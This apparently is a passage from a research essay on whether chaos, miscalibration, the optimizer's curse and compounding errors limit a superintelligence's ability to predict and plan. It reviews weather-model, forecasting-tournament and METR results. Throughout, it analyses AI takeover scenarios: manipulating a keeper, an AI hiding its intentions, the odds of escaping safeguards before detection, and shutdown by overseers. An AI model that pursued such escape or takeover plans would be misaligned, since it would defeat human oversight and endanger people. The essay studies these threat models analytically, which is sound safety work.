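AI Impacts concludes that a superintelligence with better cameras might beat us at predicting the ball's position after 8 bounces, but that nobody could predict it beyond 12. The exact number is open to doubt, because AI Impacts assumes that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits precision to an atom's width. Under this principle, an object can't have an exact position and an exact speed at the same time. For a ball as heavy as a real pinball, about 80 grams, the principle alone would allow a precision roughly ten million times finer than an atom. That would add only about ten bounces, so the argument still holds, with a limit in the low twenties.

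### The weather and its two-week limit

The atmosphere is the best-studied chaotic system that people need to predict, and machine learning has recently changed how they predict it. The new models learn from decades of weather records instead of solving the equations of physics. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models have beaten the best physics-based forecasts at ranges of up to ten days and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. They therefore offer a test of whether a better predictor can extend the limit that chaos sets on how far ahead the weather can be forecast.

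Meteorologists have long put that horizon at about two weeks, because small errors in the atmosphere affect small features such as thunderclouds, and they grow much faster there than errors in large weather systems do. The smaller the initial error, the faster it grows, so each improvement in measurement extends the horizon by less than the last. If the first tenfold improvement added four days, the second two, the third one, and so on, no amount of improvement would add more than eight days. The formula above has no such limit, since someone who could keep shrinking the initial error could predict as far ahead as they liked. Researchers in this field reserve the name "butterfly effect" for behaviour with such a limit, because it is stronger than ordinary chaos.

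Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested six machine-learning models against ICON, a physics-based model. They ran each model five times from starting conditions that differed by only 0.1% of the uncertainty in today's forecasts, and measured how far the simulated winds drifted apart. In the most detailed version of ICON, their measure of the spread grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. They then ran coarser versions of ICON for 45 days with ten different sizes of initial error. As the initial error shrank to about a tenth of today's, the forecast horizon lengthened steadily, but with smaller errors it levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

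None of the machine-learning models reproduced this consistently. Some behaved as if the weather had no limit of predictability. Others showed a limit, at 15 to 17 days in the clearest cases, but it came from noise added by the limited numerical precision of the graphics chips they ran on. Two of the models lost their fast early error growth when Selz and Craig ran them on ordinary processors.

Chen and his co-authors tested four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts, running 50 forecasts with each. In all four, errors spread from small scales to larger ones as they should, but the researchers report that the models have difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth at small scales. The evidence for this difficulty comes mainly from one model, NeuralGCM-ENS, because the other three started with so much small-scale uncertainty that it had little room to grow. Both studies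 started their forecasts from the same day, 26 June 2021, which the researchers chose for its strong storms over North America.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI weather models forecast well partly because they miss the butterfly effect. Training data leave out small, fast processes, so a model learns their average effect on the large-scale weather without tracking them, and avoids the rapid errors that tracking them would bring. The researchers tested this on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, training 12 networks of the same design on more or less complete data. The networks trained on the complete data behaved more like the toy atmosphere, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained only on the slow variables at widely spaced times.

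They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, a leading machine-learning model with versions that use different time steps. The version that moves 24 hours at a time gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that moves one hour at a time showed something like the butterfly effect but was skilful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clean than the one with the toy atmosphere, because the hourly version runs 24 times as often and its errors have more chances to build up. Still, both results suggest that a good forecaster gains a lot by choosing which details to ignore. A superintelligence might choose those details better than people have.

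Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They took 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and used the GraphCast model to adjust the starting conditions until the forecast matched the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 cases where they matched 32 days of weather, the forecasts had detectable skill for 33 days and practical skill for 27.5. They infer that large-scale weather may be predictable for at least a month, and that small-scale errors may affect it only weakly.

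No real forecaster could have made these forecasts, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the outcome. The adjustments may also have worked partly by cancelling GraphCast's mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Selz and Craig think the physics-based models are more reliable on this question. If Vonich and Hakim are right, though, the limit is a month or more instead of two weeks, and errors still grow exponentially. When they compared GraphCast forecasts from nearly identical starting conditions, the errors doubled about once a day.

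### What stays predictable, and whether people do

A chaotic system's statistics may be predictable even when its exact behavior is not. The equation in *Limits of the Technological Singularity* always gives a value between −2 and 2, and even a crude measurement can establish that range. An engineer can design a sea wall without knowing the date of the next great storm, as long as she knows how often such storms come. Heninger and Johnson expect that a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such patterns. They add that in some systems the statistics themselves drift chaotically or depend on how the system started, which makes even the averages hard to forecast.

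Heninger and Johnson are more tentative about human brains. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, but they consider it only plausible that the brain needs to amplify uncertainty from the scale of atoms to do some of what it does. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically or non-chaotically, and researchers don't know which matters more for the brain as a whole.

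If they are right, some imagined kinds of manipulation wouldn't work. In an example from AI Impacts, an AI says something to its keeper that slightly changes the keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends in factories for tiny lethal machines. No intelligence could plan this chain, because it would pass through too many chaotic systems. And if a simulation of a particular person's brain stops matching the real brain within about a second, an AI couldn't use it to try out thousands of messages and pick the one that works best.

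That argument rules out exact simulation, which persuasion doesn't require. Con artists succeed without knowing what any neuron will do, and people often predict each other by imagining themselves in the other's place. AI Impacts acknowledges this and suggests that such rules of thumb may be the best models of people that anyone can have. But an AI could have much better rules of thumb than a con artist, and chaos theory doesn't quantify how much better. AI Impacts suggests looking at the most effective brainwashing by humans, but had not done so when it published the page, which it calls a starting point for discussion.

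The same page also discusses Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's argument that intelligence helps less with long-term goals, because detailed prediction is impossible there and success depends on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that humans with the help of narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts this, because finding good rules of thumb is itself a hard task, and chief executives may also need charm or other qualities that selection for intelligence alone would miss. So the data may show only that extra intelligence helps such people less, not that it is useless to them.

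### Steering without a long forecast

AI Impacts ends its pinball example by asking how some people get much better at pinball than others. Experts catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, and they avoid the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. AI Impacts treats this as a way to work around a limit on skill, while critics treat it as a refutation. One critic says the best players can keep a ball in play for days, until tiredness stops them. The calculation only covers how far ahead anyone can predict a ball that nobody touches, so it doesn't show how long a player can keep control of one.

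With the same numbers, control can keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as a player likes. Suppose the player can nudge the ball after every bounce and measure its path to within 0.1 mm, which is a million times coarser than an atom. The error grows to 0.5 mm by the next disk, where the player measures again and corrects the path to within 0.1 mm, so the error never exceeds 0.5 mm. Without the nudges, the same player could not predict the fourth bounce.

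Engineers routinely rely on this. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor is chaotic and would escape in milliseconds without fast control systems to hold it in place. A rigid pendulum can balance upside down without any forecasting if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough. As critics of the pinball argument point out, fast reactions, good forecasts and strong interventions can partly replace one another. An agent with very fast reactions can manage with poor forecasts and gentle pushes.

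But feedback works only under certain conditions, and the pinball numbers show what they are.

The agent has to observe errors in time to correct them. If the player can look only every three bounces, the error grows to 12.5 mm between corrections, which is still less than a disk's radius. If the player looks every four bounces, the error grows to about 62 mm and the player loses control of the ball. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the weather. People can influence it a little by seeding clouds, but anyone who wanted to control it would have to adjust their actions daily as new errors grew.

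The agent also needs enough influence. If a nudge can shift the ball's path by at most 0.3 mm, it can't cancel an error of 0.5 mm. The remaining 0.2 mm grows to 1 mm by the next disk. The next nudge reduces that to 0.7 mm, which then grows to 3.5 mm, and further nudges can't stop the error from growing.

Finally, the system has to be in a state from which the agent can still recover. Once a pinball has rolled down between the flippers, the player can't save it, even with perfect measurement and very fast reflexes.

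An AI might meet these conditions for some plans and not for others. If it ran a company, it could watch sales every day and change course. If it planted an idea in one conversation and then lost contact with everyone involved, it would have no more control over the result than someone watching a pinball without touching the machine. If humans could switch the AI off at the first sign of trouble, it might be unable to recover from even one visible mistake.

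Human opponents would also use feedback. Unlike a pinball, they could notice what the AI was doing and push back, and a slower mind that checks often may be able to cancel the effects of a clever but rare intervention. They could make some choices at random, by a method the AI could neither observe nor influence, so even a perfect model of their psychology wouldn't predict those choices. But an AI might break the rules of the game, as a pinball player could by putting a magnet under the table.

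Another objection to the argument from chaos is that, if chaos is common and nobody can plan without prediction, humans should not be able to plan successfully either. But people build bridges and run vaccination campaigns in the same chaotic world. Someone who thinks chaos would stop a superintelligence but not humans has to claim that humans have already found nearly all the predictable patterns worth using. That claim is hard to show and, if true, would mean that human science is about to run out of discoveries.

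This objection refutes the claim that chaos makes superintelligence useless or impossible, but it doesn't show that an AI could carry out any particular plan. Humans fail at many things because of events they couldn't foresee, and a mind that found many more patterns than we have would still face some risk of failing this way. Chaos rules out plans that depend on a long chain of exact events with no chance to correct them, but an agent that can keep watching and adjusting could still reach goals that have many paths to them.

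### Limits that would remain with perfect information

Chaos limits a forecaster who knows the rules of a system but not its exact starting point. Other limits would apply even to a forecaster who knew both. A problem is undecidable if no step-by-step procedure can answer every case correctly. The standard example is Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to work through every step. Chaos is different from irreducibility because a chaotic system, such as the pinball, can have simple rules that take little computing power to follow.

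Ganguly combines chaos with undecidability and argues that no computable agent can work out its own prediction horizon in every possible chaotic environment, though the paper only sketches a proof. Even if the result is right, it only rules out a method that works in every environment. An agent may still be able to work out its horizon in a particular one, as in the pinball calculation, which takes only a little algebra. An AI might therefore misjudge how far ahead it can predict in an unfamiliar situation, but it could often find out by making forecasts and checking them.

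Undecidability rarely stops people from getting what they want, because they can usually choose which problems to solve. A programmer can't decide for every program whether it will stop, but can write one that obviously will. Given the choice, an AI would likewise use a design it understood rather than one it could not analyse. It would have less choice in a conflict, where an opponent could set it problems that are slow or impossible to solve.

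A more practical limit is that the number of possible futures multiplies with each step of a plan. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* tests this on 100 middle-game chess positions from games Stockfish played against itself. It compares the moves Stockfish chose after searches of different lengths with the best moves found by searching about 17 billion (2³⁴) positions. The benefit of more searching soon levelled off, and Stockfish was as likely to find the best move after about 8 million positions as after about a billion.

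The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than humans at predicting and planning. The experiment can't support this, because it gave more computing power to the same program, while a superintelligence might search better. For example, new training and a new search method made the chess engine Leela much stronger in odds games. The paper also concedes that small advantages can matter a lot in competition. It estimates that a chess player who finds a better move than the opponent 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games.

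## How far a very high probability estimate can be trusted

Suppose an AI estimates that a plan has a 99.9999% chance of success, or one failure in a million attempts, after allowing for the weather, accidents and everything else it knows it can't predict. The estimate still depends on the AI's understanding of the world, which may be wrong in ways the AI hasn't noticed. How far we can trust the estimate depends on how often plans given similar estimates succeed.

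### Calibration and accuracy

A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often things happen. Nine in ten of the events they give a 90% chance happen, and all but one in a million of the events they give a 99.9999% chance happen.

Calibration is different from accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Another forecaster who always says rain is either "certain" or "impossible", and is right nine days in ten, is more useful but badly calibrated, because one in ten of these fully confident forecasts is wrong.

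The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, and the rival scores 0.1 × 1² = 0.10.

Brier scores change little when a forecaster misjudges the probability of a near-certain event. If a certain kind of plan succeeds 99.5% of the time, a forecaster who says 99.5% can expect a score of 0.004975. One who says 99.9999% can expect 0.005000, despite understating the chance of failure by a factor of 5,000. An AI could therefore have an excellent Brier score and still be far too confident about the plans that look safest to it.

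### When the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why people should distrust extreme probabilities even when they come from careful calculations. A calculation gives the probability of an event if the argument behind it is sound. To get the probability of the event itself, one has to include the chance that the argument is flawed:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

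Here X is the event, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given". In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. For that reader, the probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

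The same holds for very high estimates, which doubt about the argument pushes down. Suppose an AI's model promises success with probability 0.999999, the model is right with probability 0.99, and the odds are even if it is wrong. The chance of success is

0.99 × 0.999999 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.995

or about 99.5%. The AI should expect one failure in 200 attempts, not one in a million. With the same doubts about its model, a promised 60% would only fall to 59.9%, so the correction matters mainly at the extremes.

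The even odds are an assumption, and a sturdy plan might do better. If the plan would still work 99% of the time when the model is wrong, its overall chance of success is about 99.99%. That is much better than 99.5%, but failure is still about 100 times as likely as estimated. With even odds, the overall chance could reach 99.9999% only if the chance of a wrong model were below about two in a million.

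Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. For an asteroid's path, the theory might be Newton's law of gravity, the model specifies which bodies to include and where they are, and the calculation turns these into a probability of impact. The argument is sound only if the theory and model are adequate and the calculation is correct. If the probabilities of these three conditions are 0.999, 0.99 and 0.999, the argument is sound with probability 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.999, or about 98.8%.

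People make mistakes of all these kinds more often than one might hope. In hospitals, where a slip can kill someone, about 1–2% of doses are wrong. A sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in roughly 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. A search routine in the standard Java libraries had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it only caused failures on very large lists. Ord and colleagues conclude from journal retraction rates that the chance of a serious flaw in a published argument is probably above one in a thousand.

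A superintelligence would presumably make far fewer arithmetic mistakes than we do. It could also check its theories more carefully, but checking is of limited help when the evidence is missing. If no government has ever faced an AI takeover, an AI has no record of how governments respond to one.

A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the 99.5% above rises to about 99.995%. But an AI that checks its own work with the same data and reasoning methods may make the same mistake twice.

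*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example of a probability nobody could have checked. When people worried that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth, a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The risk may well be negligible, but the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is certainly greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

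### When the AI picks the plan that looks best

An AI that compares many plans has an extra reason to distrust the one it rates highest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average. This is because an option can rank first either because it is good or because its value was overestimated. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the same explanation for checkout queues that move more slowly than expected and second dates that are duller than the first.

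Suppose ten plans each have a true success rate of 80%, and the AI estimates each rate with a standard error (a typical error) of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten estimates will on average be 1.54 standard errors too high. The best-looking plan will therefore appear to have a success rate of 80 + 1.54 × 5 ≈ 88%.

The effect grows with the number of options. A textbook passage in Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* puts the average disappointment at 0.85 standard errors for three equally good options and about 2 for thirty. In the example above, the best plan would look 84% likely to succeed with three options and 90% with thirty. With a million plans, the average disappointment is nearly 4.9 standard errors. If each of those plans had a true 50% chance of success and the AI judged them with a standard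 error of 10 points, the winner would look about 99% likely to succeed. A more powerful search can therefore make an AI more overconfident unless the AI also judges each plan more accurately.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when one option is much better than the rest. With three options whose true values are one standard error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard errors, and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard errors apart, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the chooser picks the best option 98% of the time. These numbers come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) published after a reader found an error in their simulation. Their original paper understated the disappointment, giving 0.22 and 0.00.

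The AI can correct its estimates by combining each one with a prior, which is what it believed about such plans before analysing them. If the true success rates of similar plans average 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the AI's estimates have a standard error of 5 points, it should give its estimate and the average equal weight. An estimate of 88% then becomes (88 + 80)/2 = 84%. If the AI knows that every plan is exactly 80% likely to work, it should ignore the 88% estimate.

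A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* showed that correcting for the curse can change which option looks best. He imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each with an estimate of its contents on the lid. One box reliably holds 50 coins, while the estimates for the other nine could be off by almost 20. The highest of those nine estimates is 60, but all nine boxes hold 45 coins. A reasoner who expects the highest of nine noisy estimates to be inflated would correctly choose the box of 50.

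A reasoner with correct priors therefore escapes the curse. But if the AI in the last example wrongly believed that similar plans succeed 90% of the time on average, it would adjust its estimate from 88% to 89%, moving further from the truth. Another commenter expected the problem to be as serious for a superintelligence as for us, because the universe is always bigger than any model of it and a mind can't fully model itself. That seems too pessimistic about familiar kinds of plan, where an AI could learn good priors from experience. The worry is more plausible for plans unlike anything anyone has tried.

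### When there have been few trials, or none

A perfect record is good evidence of reliability only if it is long. If a plan fails with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, which is about 3/n. If the failure rate were any higher, a perfect record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time.

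After 100 successes and no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. After 1,000, it could be 0.3%. An AI would need about three million successes without a failure to support a claimed 99.9999% chance of success by track record alone.

The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound, and people often have good reasons to think so. Engineers can be confident that a bridge will stand without building three million copies, because they test the steel and calculate the loads. But their confidence then depends on the calculation, so they must again allow for the possibility that the model is wrong.

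Simulations have the same problem. If an AI simulated a takeover three million times and nothing went wrong, it would learn only that the plan almost never fails in the simulation. If it thought there was a 1% chance that the simulation left out something important, running it more times would not reduce that 1%.

AI systems can get more practice than people at forecasting ordinary events. Some forecasting companies give their AI a snapshot of past data, ask it about events that have since happened, then change its instructions and ask again. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* points out that human forecasters can't do this, because they can't wipe their own memories. Such practice would help an AI learn how often bills pass or ceasefires hold, but it isn't possible for AI takeovers, because there is no record of past ones.

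### Whether a superintelligence would still make mistakes

The LessWrong essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* (juggins, 2025) argues in five steps that any agent, however intelligent, learns partly by failing.

1. What matters about intelligence is know-how, the ability to act successfully. Knowing facts is useful because it helps with this.
2. Agents gain new know-how largely by trying things and failing. Even theoretical knowledge is mostly a record of what happened when somebody tried something.
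3. However much an agent has mastered, there are harder tasks that it can attempt but can't yet do reliably. These make up its "incompetence gap".
4. As an AI becomes more capable, it takes on harder tasks, so the gap moves upwards and does not close.
5. A superintelligence that tries something radically new will therefore sometimes fail.

One commenter argued that an agent can learn from others' failures instead of its own, as people do through schools and books. The commenter also thought that existing data contain a great deal of know-how that nobody has extracted, and that an AI might work out how to do some things no human has ever done without running any new experiments. juggins agreed that knowledge reduces the number of failures needed, but replied that there would be no existing knowledge to use for something radically new.

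People disagree about how new a dangerous plan would have to be. Hacking, fraud and blackmail have long histories, and an AI could read about thousands of failed attempts. Building a self-copying machine out of proteins would be much newer. Nobody has measured how much untapped know-how today's data contain, so the disagreement is hard to settle by argument.

Another commenter expected a sufficiently extreme superintelligence to make almost no mistakes, because it would build simulations. Ordinary models need a lot of data to set their many parameters. A simulation made of millions of identical parts needs less data, because the same few parameters describe every part. On this view, an AI could model atoms to simulate molecules, then use molecules to model cells, cells to model humans, and humans to model the world.

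Simulation works best for simple things such as atoms. All hydrogen atoms of the same kind follow the same rules, but people differ, so an AI would have to learn about each important person separately. Small errors in chaotic systems would also grow as the simulation ran. The commenter made an exception for smarter superintelligences, since simulating one would amount to building it.

The fourth step of juggins's argument is also open to doubt. An AI doesn't have to work at the edge of its ability. If it can reach its goal using only methods it has mastered, it can avoid the incompetence gap, much as an experienced climber can choose an easy route. So the argument supports the claim that a superintelligence is likely to fail at some things, but it doesn't show how likely any particular plan is to fail.

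Such failures would help humans only if they weakened the AI at the wrong moment or humans could take advantage of them. A commenter pointed out that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was wrong, and that mistakes like this don't help chimpanzees in a conflict with us. That seems right about mathematical mistakes. Human mistakes in handling chimpanzees do sometimes let one escape, although they have never made us lose control of the planet.

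juggins does not offer the argument as reassurance. In reply to comments, juggins wrote that humans wouldn't recognise a superintelligence's errors, that it would be able to kill us if it wanted to, and that killing everyone would not stay in its incompetence gap for long. The essay's main worry is that it might kill us by accident. juggins also expected that AI systems would make many visible mistakes on the way to superintelligence, because companies would release them before they were reliable, and that an AI aware of its own fallibility might refuse risky tasks.

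### How well AI predicts human events

An AI planning against humans would need to predict what people and institutions will do. The best available test of that ability is forecasting tournaments, where bots and people give probabilities for events such as elections, price changes and new laws. Skill can extend the range of useful forecasts a good deal. According to 2015 research that Hindustan Times describes, superforecasters, the people with the best records in such tournaments, could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen about as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

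ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. The superforecasters took part in 2024 and clearly beat the best language model. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, a later update from the institute, reported that the superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017 Brier points and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

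It seems to have happened sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models with a process for breaking questions down and searching for information. It also ranked above the typical superforecaster on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. Questions generated from databases, such as those about future share prices, are probably easier for machines, and AI had already caught up with superforecasters on those in May.

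"Indistinguishable" doesn't mean "equal", and there are several reasons for caution.

- The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the AI systems answer different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but it says that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.
- Many systems enter. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* said that with enough evaluations one would eventually pass the human mark by chance. This is the optimizer's curse again. (Good Judgment sells forecasts by humans, so it has an interest in the result.)
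- On the market questions, forecasters can see the market's price. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than that price, and that none demonstrably beat it.

Bots have also done well in live forecasting contests against people. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, Hindustan Times reports. The cup's questions included the price of crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the cup only covers events up to four months ahead.

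Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores against the professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
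| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In summer 2026 the two teams scored about the same. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the typical bot was much worse than the best.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They thought that much of the remaining error comes from the unpredictability of the events rather than the limits of human thinking. When they wrote this, professional forecasters were comfortably beating bots. By late 2026, AI had drawn level with the best human teams but had not clearly passed them, so the prediction still holds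 as worded, though only just. If the bots' scores level off near the professionals', that will support the idea that little more can be predicted, whereas continued improvement will show that humans had missed a lot.

### What forecasting records show about extreme confidence

Even a good forecasting record provides little support for a probability estimate of 99.9999%. In the earlier ForecastBench update, the best AI systems had a Brier score of about 0.102. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get that score by giving every event either an 88% or a 12% chance. The superforecasters' score corresponds to chances of about 91% or 9%. Real forecasters vary their probabilities, but the comparison shows how much uncertainty typically remains after the best analysis by people or machines.

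Overall scores also mix calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Metaculus (2026) says its benchmark takes account of both. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, reports that AI agents in 2026 were close to human performance but were sometimes too confident in their reasoning or applied probability incorrectly. Human forecasters have these problems too, and according to the article they can probably be overcome. Even if a bot gave 99.9999% to 300 events and all of them happened, this would show only that its failure rate at that level was probably below 1%.

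Spectacular successes are weaker evidence of skill than they seem. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history. Skill probably contributed, but looking only at the most successful of many accounts also selects for luck.

Planning also requires forecasts of what will happen if the planner takes a particular action. These are harder than the forecasts most tournaments test, which are about whether something will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought the newer systems were still worse at these than top superforecasters, but expected gradual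 improvement.

Even a good conditional forecast may mislead a planner. Suppose companies that hire a certain law firm usually lose their cases, perhaps because only companies in serious trouble hire it. The forecast "if a company hires this firm, it will probably lose" would then be correct, but a company that avoided the firm because of it might be making a mistake. An AI choosing its next move needs to know what the move would cause. It can learn this by experimenting with small, reversible actions, such as changing a price or sending different versions of an email, but it can't rehearse an open attack on humanity this way.

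## Success over many steps and many trials

An AI's long plan may succeed only if nearly all of its actions work. Even if the AI can trust its estimate for each action, the chance that they all work may be far lower than the chance that any particular one does. By contrast, someone who can make many attempts and needs only one success may do well with poor odds on each attempt.

Suppose a plan has n steps, each step works with probability p, and the steps are independent. The chance that they all work is

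pⁿ

If a plan has 1,000 independent steps that must all work, and each works 99.9% of the time, the plan succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so it fails almost two times in three.

Now suppose that an event has probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An event with a 0.1% chance per trial therefore has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in 1,000 trials.

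The table gives the chance that every step works. Cutting the error rate to a tenth allows a plan ten times as long with about the same chance of success.

| Chance that each step works | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The number of steps in a plan depends on how finely someone divides it. Renting a server could be one step or thirty. Dividing it into thirty doesn't make the plan less likely to work, because each small step is easier than the whole. So the claim that a takeover would need a thousand steps proves little unless one also knows the error rate for steps of that size.

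### Rare failures and rare successes

Companies that run AI systems at large scale have to account for the second formula. If a system misbehaves in one conversation in a million and holds a million conversations a day, there is a 63% chance that it misbehaves at least once on any given day.

The same formula covers rare events that the AI wants. If a safeguard stops 99.9% of escape attempts and AI systems make 1,000 independent attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. But an AI that is hiding its intentions and has a 0.1% chance each day of giving them away also has a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 days. As time passes, it becomes more likely both that the overseers fail to stop an attempt and that the AI is exposed.

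Suppose each time an AI tries to escape, it has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and a 1% chance of alerting humans, who then shut it down. If neither happens, it can try again with the same odds. Even with unlimited attempts, its chance of escaping before humans catch it is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 9%.

### Errors that come together

Both formulas assume that outcomes are independent, which is seldom true of real plans. An AI that misunderstands a company's computer network will make mistakes at many steps, while one that understands it may make none.

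Suppose that half the time an AI understands its task and makes no errors, and the other half it makes errors at 0.2% of steps. Its average error rate is 0.1%, as before, but its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is (1 + 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰)/2, or about 57% instead of 37%. Clustering the errors helps a plan that needs every step to work, because many of them fall in attempts that would have failed anyway.

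Clustering has the opposite effect for someone who needs only one success in many attempts. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a safeguard has no holes and a 50% chance that it lets through 0.2% of attempts. The average attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 43%, compared with 63% if each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance.

### Harmless errors and repairs

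The pⁿ formula also assumes that any error ruins the plan, but most errors in ordinary work don't. A spelling mistake in an email rarely changes what the recipient does. If an AI makes errors at 1% of steps but only one error in ten ruins the plan, it completes a 100-step plan about 90% of the time, compared with 37% if every error ruined the plan.

An AI can also catch errors and repair them. If it makes errors at a rate e per step and repairs a share r of them, its chance of finishing n steps without a lasting error is

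(1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

If an AI makes errors at 1% of steps and repairs 95% of them, 0.05% of steps leave a lasting error. Its chance of success over 100 steps is then 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Without repairs, it would be 37%.

On a longer plan, the AI has to repair a larger share of its errors to succeed as often. With the same rates, a plan with 1,000 steps succeeds about 61% of the time, and the AI would have to repair about 99.5% of its errors to get back to 95%.

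An AI can fix only the errors it notices. Suppose 1% of steps contain an error, and one in ten of those errors comes from a false belief that the checker shares. More checking of the same kind would not catch these errors. Even if the checker catches all the others, 0.1% of steps still leave a lasting error, so a plan with 1,000 steps succeeds only 37% of the time.

Some errors are also impossible to undo. An AI can correct a faulty line of code before anyone runs it, but it can't make a person forget a threatening message. Corrections can introduce new errors or take too long. The objection that small chances of failure add up is therefore strongest for errors that the AI can't detect or reverse. A long plan may contain few or many of these.

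### The half-life of an AI agent

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, has measured how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. Its original test suite has 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, and fits a curve to each AI's success rate at different lengths. The AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

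In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggested that these results could be explained if each AI agent has a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that hasn't failed yet always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of the task. Minutes here measure how long a human would need, not the AI's own running time. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so each agent would have a half-life equal to its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance at two hours and about 6% at four.

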